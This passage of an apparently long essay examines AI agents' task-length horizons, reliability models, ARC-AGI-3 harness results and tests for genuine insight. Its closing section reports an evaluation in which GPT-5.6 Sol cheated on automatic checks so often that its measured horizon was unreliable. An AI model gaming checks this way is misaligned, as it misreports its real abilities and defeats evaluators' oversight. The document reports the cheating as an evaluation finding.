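Horizons can also grow without any gain in cleverness. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculated how far reliability alone would take an agent. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The number of steps the agent can complete with success rate s is then

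H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it has even odds of completing 69 steps. At 99.5% that rises to 138 steps, and at 99.75% to 277. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon, even though the first adds half a percentage point of accuracy and the second only a quarter. In principle, METR's whole trend could come from agents halving their error rate every seven months.

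Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the freely available Qwen3 and Gemma3 models fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, even though extra knowledge was no help in the task.

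Models that reason at length before answering did far better. In 2025, when given all the words at once, GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, about five times as many as Claude Sonnet 4, which could manage 432. Gemini 2.5 Pro could manage 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude one in about 1,900.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model and corrected its mistakes by voting. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system gave fresh copies of GPT-4.1 mini the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow. It discarded answers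 that were too long or badly formatted, and collected the rest until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. The system completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

When there are only two candidate answers and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

A model that got one move in 100 wrong would have almost no chance of making a million correct moves unaided. If it answered each move repeatedly, with each answer counting as a vote, until one answer led by four, it would complete the whole puzzle about 99% of the time.

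A person making one move a second would need 291 hours to finish this puzzle, well over a working month. The researchers supplied the strategy so that they could test the ability to follow instructions separately from the ability to work out a solution. The task is contrived, since a few lines of ordinary code can solve it, but it is a clear case of a system completing a month of work without coming up with any ideas.

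### The half-life of an agent

It is a separate question whether agents in METR's data fail long tasks because of slips at a steady rate. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that something close to this was true. On his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

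probability of success = 2^(−t / h)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h is the 50% horizon, which is now a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The 80% horizon should then be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon is 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's figure of 15. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be 93 minutes, but METR's figure is 27.

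Some of that gap may be noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 289-minute estimate runs from 109 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR also reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so the 27-minute estimate is not an independent measurement, and better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% figure.

But the problem isn't limited to Opus 4.5. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long things survive, which allows the failure rate to change:

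probability of success = e^(−(t / λ)^κ)

The number λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant when κ is 1, as Ord had assumed, and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Every model had a κ below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his constant rate was probably wrong. He estimated κ at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for METR's human testers.

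Jacob Hilton offered a different explanation in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task has more steps, so it is more likely to include a particularly hard one, and an agent may fail because of that step alone. In his simplified version the chance of success is h / (h + t), so an agent completes a third of the tasks that are twice as long as its horizon. Here is what each account implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes:

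| Account | 80% horizon | Success on a 578-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 25% |
| Falling failure rate, κ = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 35% |
| Hardest step decides | 72 minutes | 33% |
| METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes | 40% |

None of the three simple accounts gives a curve as flat as the one METR fitted. Ord replied to Hilton that a real task is more like a series of steps of varying difficulty, all of which the agent must complete. Hilton thought the ideal account would include both more steps and harder ones, but that the data were too noisy to fit it. The curves differ most at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull version gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does. METR estimates that measuring that horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length.

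A falling failure rate could mean that agents get better as they work through a task, or it could come from mixing easy and hard tasks. METR's data can't directly show that agents improve, because they record whether agents completed tasks of different lengths, not when each failed attempt went wrong. Ord points out that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly than an exponential even when the risk within each task is constant. Nguyen and Fithian found that agents reliably complete some tasks and reliably fail others, which makes the mix of tasks a likely explanation.

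That is evidence against the view that agents fail long tasks only through random slips, but it doesn't show that the decisive steps need new ideas. A step can also be hard because it depends on obscure knowledge or requires the agent to read something off a screen.

### Models that do not learn on the job

Human testers' success rate fell more slowly with task length than the agents' did. The testers completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their failure rate had been constant, they would have completed 0.5^8, or about 0.4%, of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord's paper gives the constant-rate prediction as 6%, but his own rule of squaring the success rate each time the length doubles gives 0.4%.

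One commenter on METR's announcement attributed the difference to learning. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed while the model works on a task. A person who fails at a step may repeat it until it becomes easy, and can still do it days later. A model with fixed weights has to find a solution using the abilities it started with. The commenter expected a slower, more human decline from models that could update their weights as they worked.

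If this is right, it affects a model's ability to come up with new ideas as well as its ability to work for a long time. The designer of the new lidar relied on concepts developed on the job. A model that works out a concept on Monday can write it down, but on Tuesday it has to reread the note, and it may not be able to use the concept as fluently as one it learned in training.

METR's researchers pointed out that models with fixed weights can still learn a lot from the text in their context, with no clear limit. In their review of failed attempts, o1 was about a sixth as likely as an earlier version of GPT-4 to have failed by repeating an action that had already failed.

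Sinha and colleagues found that some models made more mistakes on later turns when the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier ones, which is close to the opposite of improving with practice. Larger models had the same problem. Models trained to reason before answering did not, possibly because the system removed their earlier reasoning from the record or because their training rewarded success instead of likely-sounding continuations.

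The gap in METR's data between humans and agents is also uncertain. Ord notes that the human curve combines people of different ability, which would flatten it even if nobody learned anything during a task. Hamilton found no sign that κ had moved towards the human value as models improved, though he cautions that the estimates for weaker models are based on little data.

### Steps that need an idea

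The best argument that long tasks do require cleverness is that long real projects are rarely routine throughout. At some point in a month of engineering, the usual methods stop working and someone has to think of something else. An agent that can't do this will fail, however reliable it is at the rest.

Suppose such steps arrive at random, on average once per 20 hours of human work, and that the agent does everything else perfectly but always fails at these. It completes a task only if the task happens to contain none of them. For a task of t hours, the chance of that is

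e^(−t / 20)

For a 40-hour task this is e^(−2), or about 14%, and for a working month it is about 0.02%. The agent's 50% horizon cannot exceed 20 × ln 2, or about 14 hours, however reliable the agent becomes.

The formula also works in reverse. If an agent has a one-month horizon, steps that always defeat it can't occur more often than about once per 241 hours of the work tested, or once in six 40-hour weeks. If agents reached such a horizon on a fair sample of real projects, a defender of the March objection would have to claim either that projects hardly ever need ideas, which would be a strange claim about research, or that the agents had found routine ways to do without them.

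The bound depends on the tasks being a fair sample, though. Suppose only a share f of the tasks in a suite come from work where such steps occur, and the rest are routine throughout. The agent's success rate can then be as high as

(1 − f) + f × e^(−t / 20)

If none of the tasks are routine (f = 1), the success rate on 40-hour tasks is the original 14%. If half are routine, it is 57%, and it stays above 50% however long the tasks become, so the agent could have an unlimited 50% horizon without ever having a new idea. If all the tasks are routine, the limit is 100%.

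Several features of benchmarks suggest that they leave out steps that need ideas. Each task needs a clear description and an automatic score, and METR's timings come from people who succeeded in a limited time. METR also wrote in a 2026 note that designers mostly write tasks that models can't yet do but might be able to do within one or two years, which may bias the selection. Companies can also train models on any kind of task that a program can score, so a model may have practised thousands of times a step that would need an idea from a newcomer.

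The ideas that matter most for superintelligence may also take longer to invent than these tasks last. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* estimates that inventing an important new idea tends to take at least a month, and possibly as long as a doctoral thesis. The longest task in METR's original suite takes about 30 hours, so if that estimate is right, the suite contains no ideas of this kind, though it can contain smaller ones, such as the idea that solves a visual puzzle in a minute.

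### Many fast copies of a routine worker

If agents became tireless at routine work of any length but never had a new idea, a company could still run a million of them at once, each working much faster than a person. That speed would not make them a speed superintelligence, because they could do only the routine part of human work. They could also help build a better successor, a separate route to superintelligence that depends on how much of AI research is routine.

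It is harder to say whether they could form a collective superintelligence. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that systems like theirs may be able to solve problems "at the level of organizations and societies", and their copies together solved a puzzle that a single copy could not. But the researchers had chosen how to divide the puzzle into steps, and they say that how to find good divisions automatically is an open question. Much real work is also hard to divide. When one commenter on METR's announcement proposed treating 160 years of work as one year's work for 160 people, others replied that adding programmers to a project often slows it down and that some steps have to wait for earlier ones.

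Voting is also the wrong way to find a new idea, because it favours the most common answer. Suppose one copy in ten has the right idea and the other nine give the same wrong answer. If an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the right idea wins one time in 730.

The same copies do very well if there is a reliable test for the right answer. Across 44 independent attempts, there is a 99% chance that at least one produces the idea, and the test then identifies it. Even if only one attempt in a million produced it, a million attempts would find it about 63% of the time. A collective like this could make discoveries in fields where answers are easy to test, even if its members almost never had a good idea individually.

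A collective of AI agents whose members never had a new idea could still find some new combinations of old methods by trying them all. With 10,000 known methods there are about 50 million pairs, which a large enough collective might get through if each test used few resources. There are about 167 billion combinations of three, so the collective would soon need a way to choose which ones to try.

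## What counts as cleverness, and the tests proposed from 2025 on

Choosing which combinations to try, when there are far too many to try them all, is close to what people usually mean by cleverness. In early 2025, several writers argued that language models could not do this. Their evidence was that the models had been trained on almost everything written but had made no known discoveries.

### The challenge of early 2025

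In *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, the theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth (2025) claimed that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". He reasoned that this record would make no sense if intelligence were a single quantity that developers could increase, because the models already knew more than any human. He concluded that intelligence must consist of several distinct functions, some of which the models lacked. He suspected that these included learning efficiently from the information at hand and continuing to learn from one conversation to the next.

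Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel making the same point with a medical example. He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a cure in the connection. The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog, had joked in 2023 that models probably had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 Cowen was less sure. Patel reported that nobody had given him a good answer.

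Cowen's joke may be part of the answer. A person can stumble on a good connection while thinking about something else, but a model normally works only when prompted, and people rarely ask it to link distant facts. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, asked what in a model's training would favour unlikely connections, since most of them are not the predictable next word. One commenter suggested having models write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, which lets software check every step, and rewarding any proof that passes, however unusual its approach. If models can find connections but don't look for them, that should be easier to fix than a missing ability.

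Abram Demski responded to Wyeth with a question, *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* He had heard second-hand about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis. A language model gave a probable cause and suggested a change, which worked. The idea seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had copied it, but could not find it online. Demski asked whether anyone could confirm the story or offer a better one.

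The early replies show that the matter is hard to settle with anecdotes. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz had reported a novel immunotherapy idea from OpenAI's o1-pro, but nobody in the discussion knew whether it worked. Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, had offered five about drug-resistant bacteria, and one matched a result the researchers had not yet published. A commenter then found that the researchers had published a related finding and had given it to the system. A system that offers more hypotheses is also more likely to offer one that resembles an answer the reader already knows.

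### How many people would pass

A commenter under Wyeth's post pointed out that almost no humans have made an important discovery either. Millions of people must have looked at accurate world maps without thinking of continental drift, and farmers bred animals selectively for centuries before Darwin and Wallace applied the idea to nature. The commenter also doubted that anyone had properly tried to get models to make discoveries. A talented student gets years of guidance, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, before producing original work. The commenter thought failure would mean little until people had given models similar guidance hundreds of times, in different fields.

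Wyeth gave two answers. The first was that a model's failure is more surprising than a person's because the model knows so much more. The second was that although major discoveries come mostly from the top 1% of people, many others can carry out a project that takes a mediocre employee a week or a month, and models at the time could not. The second answer partly concedes to people who take METR's chart seriously, because it counts unremarkable long projects as evidence about the missing functions, while the March objection treats those projects as irrelevant.

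Another participant thought a few insights proved little, since a model could produce them by chance. The participant wanted to see a model generate and recognise genuine insights by itself, at least as often as human scientists do. Demski objected that he had set out to test a different claim, that models had never produced a genuine insight at all.

The stricter version is the better test, mostly because it includes the word "recognise". One commenter noted that a short script could print definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q". With 1,000 properties, it would print 999,000 definitions, and a few would probably be both new and useful. Nobody would call the script clever, since a mathematician would still have to find the good ones. The requirement of a human rate is vaguer, because it could mean insights per year, per dollar or per attempt.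 A large collective of agents could match a scientist's yearly output while succeeding only once in a million attempts.

### Definitions that survive a success

A working definition of cleverness is finding an approach that nobody taught the solver and that known steps would not reach with a practical amount of effort. A good definition should not exclude most of what humans do, and critics should not be able to change it each time a machine meets it. Most proposed definitions fail one of these conditions.

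In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Patel's medical example does. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules, such as a new chess opening or a new proof by standard techniques. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things they could not before. The first non-Euclidean geometries, which dropped one of Euclid's axioms, are a common example.

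Combination alone is too weak a requirement, since the script that prints definitions meets it, but it can still matter a great deal. A reader of Andy Masley's blog compared language models to the producer J Dilla, who made original music by cutting up and rearranging existing recordings. Requiring transformation is too strict, because most scientists never achieve it. A critic can also easily shift that requirement after any success by describing a larger set of rules that already contained the new idea and calling the discovery exploration.

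Boden distinguished ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. A student who reinvents a known proof without having seen it has done the same thinking as the first discoverer. This suggests that researchers can test for cleverness without waiting for a discovery new in history, if they know what the solver has already seen.

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) divides discoveries into computational and conceptual ones. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved a very hard but well-understood computational problem. A conceptual discovery, such as natural selection, is an idea that people can explain in words and build on. The distinction is useful, but RAND expected the argument to continue, because correct new results aren't hard to produce and researchers disagree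 about which ones are interesting.

Chollet's measure, efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks, does not exclude ordinary people, who learn new games and jobs all the time. Its weakness is that outsiders often can't tell whether a model has already practised on similar tasks.

### Search against a checker

The working definition excludes results that known steps could reach affordably. The usual rival explanation for a machine's discovery is search against a checker, which means generating many candidate answers and keeping those that an automatic test accepts. Its average cost is

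expected cost = cost per attempt / chance of success per attempt

Suppose a puzzle's only solution is a sequence of six operations, each chosen from a list of 100. There are 100^6, or a trillion, possible sequences. A computer that tests 10,000 a second needs about three years to try them all. A solver whose guesses are right once in a thousand needs about a tenth of a second at the same speed. Both search, but the second solver's guesses are a billion times more likely to be right, and that factor is a reasonable measure of what the solver contributes beyond testing many sequences.

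This definition requires a critic to give a number, so it is harder to change afterwards than Boden's. But it depends on the price of computing. A thousand such computers would finish the blind search in about 28 hours, so a result that needed an insight in one decade may need only enough money for a blind search in the next.

FunSearch, a DeepMind system mentioned in the replies to Demski, is a real case. It looked for large "cap sets", collections of points in a grid with no three in a line. A language model wrote millions of short programs for building them, a checker scored the results, and the system used the best programs as starting points for more. A few programs produced a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, a new record.

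That grid has 3^8 = 6,561 points, and there are more than 10^700 ways to choose 512 of them, so a few successes in millions of attempts is far better than blind guessing. But the fair comparison is with other good search methods. One participant, who had used language models to solve open cases of a related kind of problem, thought that people willing to tune several existing methods could probably have solved those cases too.

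Human insight may also be partly search. Another participant described mathematical research as thinking of five half-baked generalisations, rejecting four, finding that the fifth fails too, and noticing something interesting on the way. If that is right, a model that proposes ideas for a mathematician to filter is doing part of what counts as insight when one person does both. When a model takes over the filtering too, the change will then look like a sudden jump to people who credited only the mathematician.

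Good filtering is easy to automate only where software can check the result. Software can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether a new mathematical framework is worth adopting.

### Short puzzles that need an idea

The ARC-AGI series is the longest-running attempt to test for small ideas. In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one. They closely resemble the matrix puzzles in the March exchange.

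The first progress came from brute-force search. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered immediately did badly, however large they were. In 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% by continuing to train on each puzzle as it arrived. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, were the first language models to do well.

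ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. ARC Prize (2025) reported that a team from NVIDIA got the top competition score, 24%, using a small model. Large commercial models also improved quickly, and by March 2026 ARC Prize considered them excellent at this kind of reasoning.

*ARC-AGI-3* also suggests that the models had been trained on similar puzzles. While Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was solving a puzzle, its written reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC-AGI uses, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test. The paper describes how a developer could train a model for the test. The model generates millions of new puzzles of the same type, solves them, and trains on the solutions that a checker confirms.

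ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small video games instead. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid, has a handful of actions, and isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers made blind search nearly useless by requiring that random play beat a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. They kept 110 of the 135 games private and made those different in kind from the public ones.

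The score measures how many actions a player needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

The ratio is capped at 1.15. If people need 10 actions to finish a level and an AI needs 100, the AI scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and a player can't get full marks for a game without finishing it.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The designers kept only games that met this standard. Similarly, AI Engineer (2025) reports that people could solve every ARC-AGI-2 task, but not every person solved them all. The human baseline for actions is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out failures, as METR's timings do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*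 (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who finished every level but used 44% more actions than the baseline would get about that score.

### The two harnesses

No leading model scored above 0.5% at launch. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's moves back.

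ARC Prize wanted to test models with as little harness as possible, because a harness can contain its designer's cleverness. In one early test on a variant of a game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built using some of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness was handicapping its models. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, a method called "compaction", GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled.

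*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives results for the Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes, and for the Provider Adapter, which lets the model use the memory features its developer built.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | private | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | private | 7.8% | – |
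| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% because the two figures come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness alone, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers cannot use the adapter. The complaint matters for ranking companies, but less for comparing Astra with people. A person taking the test remembers what they were thinking one move ago, and ARC Prize describes the adapter as supplying memory but no strategies for the games. The 99.9% figure therefore seems the fairer measure of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game.

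With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter. This is hard to explain if the adapter helped only by preserving hidden reasoning, because there should have been little to preserve at that setting. The way the adapter condenses long histories may matter more.

At its highest reasoning setting with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it did not win by trying everything. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded, but found that once a model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as a human. Astra recorded the rules of each game in its notes, using a compact shorthand it made up as it went. The scoring does not count moves a model tries out in its reasoning, so Astra could still search there without penalty, but only after working out the rules well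 enough to predict what each move would do.

The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, averaged over the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Agents have improved at short puzzles as well as long routine work. The objector in March 2025 could have predicted that they would improve only at the routine work. A weaker version of the objection remains, because OpenAI may have trained Astra on many games of this type, and the score can't show whether it did. The games are also small and fully determined, and a person can usually finish one within 20 minutes. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and is considering how to test open-ended innovation next.

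### Rediscovery

A puzzle designer can guarantee that a task is new but not that it matters. In the rediscovery test, a model trained only on text written before some date has to make a discovery that people made later. The discovery is new to the model and already known to be important. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed ending the training text at 1911 and seeing whether the model arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

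A success would be impressive, but it would need careful interpretation because much of the groundwork existed by 1911. Einstein had already published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and had used it to predict that gravity bends light. The mathematics of curved spaces was also in print. The remaining step was to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time and find the right equations. A model could check its equations against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted. A cutoff of 1904 would make the test much harder. Running it with several cutoffs would show how much of the groundwork a model needs, which is more informative than a single pass or fail.

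The examiner can also reveal part of the answer. Asking for "a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity" shows the model which problem to work on. If the model writes 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picks out Einstein's, the physicist, not the model, has recognised the right one. A collection of old texts can also include later knowledge, through wrongly dated scans or modern introductions to reprinted books.

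Failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, so the model might be too weak to do physics at all. Every physicist of 1911 except Einstein and perhaps a few others would have failed too.

Smaller discoveries avoid some of these problems. One could collect several hundred findings that scientists published after a current model's training ended, and measure how many the model reaches from the earlier literature. Masley's reader suggested the simpler experiment of removing one concept, such as negative numbers, from the training text and seeing whether the model invents it. Removing the concept completely would be difficult, because text about debts, temperatures and bank balances also contains clues to it.

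### Open problems and missing hints

Unsolved problems have no answers to leak, but results on them can mislead if only the successes are reported. Suppose a company runs its agent on 1,000 open problems, and 1% of them can be solved by a standard method that nobody has bothered to apply. The agent will solve about ten without having a new idea, and the announcement may not mention the other 990.

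Registering the problems in advance deals with much of this. Before anyone runs the agent, the organisers publish the list of problems, the number of attempts allowed, the budget and the method of checking, and afterwards they report every result. They should also ask specialists beforehand how hard people have tried to solve each problem and how much a solution would matter, because a problem tends to look easier once it is solved. FrontierMath Open Problems labels its unsolved mathematics problems in this way, for example as "Moderately Interesting". Registration can't test whether an agent would have picked a good problem itself, and picking good problems is a large part of research.

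It also helps to vary how much guidance the agent gets. In ASI-Bench, a set of 60 research tasks in 11 scientific fields, the guidance ranges from the full method to only the objective and the data. A November 2026 press release by Unizen AI, a Swedish company advertising its own result, reports that the 18 AI systems in the benchmark's paper averaged about 51 points out of 100 with the full method and about 27 without it. Nearly half of the higher score therefore depended on someone else supplying the method.

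Unizen's own engine scored just under 80 at every level of guidance. It runs mathematical models that the company built for each task, and it contains no language model and does not read the guidance. It needed no hints because its designers had already put the approach into the software, so doing well without hints is evidence of cleverness only if the approach isn't built in.

### A checklist for a claimed insight

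A reader can put these questions to any announcement that an AI system has had a new idea:

1. **Prior literature.** Did the result, or the method behind it, already exist somewhere, perhaps under another name or in a neighbouring field?
2. **Choice of problem.** Who picked it, and from how many?
3. **Human hints.** What did the prompt, the harness and the supplied papers give away?
4. **Attempts and cost.** How many tries did it take, at what price, and how would an ordinary search have done on the same budget?
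5. **The checker.** What separated the good answer from the bad ones, and did a person do part of that work?
6. **Importance.** What do specialists with no stake in the system think of the result, and did anyone ask them before it came out?

In a hypothetical example, a company announces that its agent has "discovered a breakthrough" in error-correcting codes. Such a code is a list of binary words that differ from one another in enough places for a receiver to repair a garbled message. Longer lists are better, and the agent has found one with 1,200 words, beating the old record of 1,150.

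No earlier paper contains the list of code words, but a 2004 paper built similar codes for a different word length by requiring the words to form a symmetrical pattern. The company ran its agent on 300 entries in a public table of records and improved four of them. In the prompt, the company suggested looking for symmetry. The agent wrote two million programs at a cost of $40,000, while a conventional search with the same budget fell well short of the old record. The check is not in dispute, since a computer can compare all 719,400 pairs of words in a moment. Three specialists call the result a welcome improvement but say they have learned nothing from it about codes in general.

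The list is new, and the conventional search failed, which suggests that the agent's guesses helped. But the most useful idea, symmetry, came from the 2004 paper through the prompt, and one might expect four successes in 300 if a few of the records were weak. The company could learn much more by spending another $40,000 to run the agent on the same 300 entries without the suggestion about symmetry. If the agent broke the record again, using a method that the specialists could explain and reuse, they would have good reason to call it clever.

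## Late 2025 to 2026: agents finish long projects when results are cheap to check

Agents were outgrowing METR's task suite, so in January 2026 METR released a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest.

### Horizons of a working day and more

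| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
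| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | at least 16 hours | – |

The first five rows are from the January release. In March METR corrected an error that had inflated recent models' measured horizons, and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction. In May METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

On the new suite, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The old suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same periods. Some of this speed-up comes from the change of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper even though the models are the same. But growth was fast on both suites. METR put it at about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, or one doubling every three and a half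 months.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January release, attributed much of this pace to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. They can't keep scaling it up so quickly once it takes a sizeable share of their computing budget, so the commentary predicted a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027.

These later doublings are harder to dismiss than some of the earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty changes little between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but above that it rises nearly in step with each doubling of human time. An agent whose task length grows from five hours to ten has therefore learned to do harder tasks.

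METR also doesn't count repetition toward a task's length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes new estimates, treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Converting 500 files would be a five-minute task done 500 times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. The March objector's "long tasks which require no real cleverness" can't all have been repetitive work like converting files, because METR's suite contains hardly any of it.

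### Twelve hours or one

The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 drew a lot of attention in February 2026. Anthropic had released the model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was more than twice as long. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). One forecaster predicted horizons of 2 to 3.5 working weeks by December.

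Others pointed to the 80% horizon, which was only about an hour. Commenters noted that it was close to the straight line through earlier models, so Opus 4.6 looked like an ordinary improvement by that measure, even though its 50% horizon looked like a leap. Some dismissed the 50% figure as noise because the test suite had too few hard tasks left.

METR (2026) examined the question in a technical note in March. It had just fixed an error in its fitting procedure, a penalty on steep curves that made every model's curve too flat. The error had raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models by up to 20% and generally lowered 80% horizons.

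A larger distortion remained because strong models occasionally fail very short tasks, and METR's type of curve assigns almost no probability to such failures unless the whole curve is flat. In the note, changing Opus 4.6's record so that it had passed every task under 15 minutes nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours, but cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the new record was strictly better. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its horizons would be about eight hours and two hours, the same ratio of four that METR had found for models in early 2025.

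So the gap between 12 hours and one hour is partly an artefact. The rest of the gap is more relevant to the dispute over cleverness. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model could have seen the answers in training. Without those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores were legitimate.

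The drop comes almost entirely from the machine learning problems in RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. METR observed that Opus 4.6 was particularly good at optimisation problems like these. Much of the most discussed jump in the chart's history therefore came from a few problems where an agent can often measure its own progress.

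One exception was a version of "symbolic regression" in which limited tests make trial and error harder. Opus 4.5 never succeeded at it, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 83% of the time. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single public task.

### When the agent cheats

Agents can also pass an automatic check without doing the work. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating so often that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how the cheating was scored. METR did not consider the resulting figures robust.

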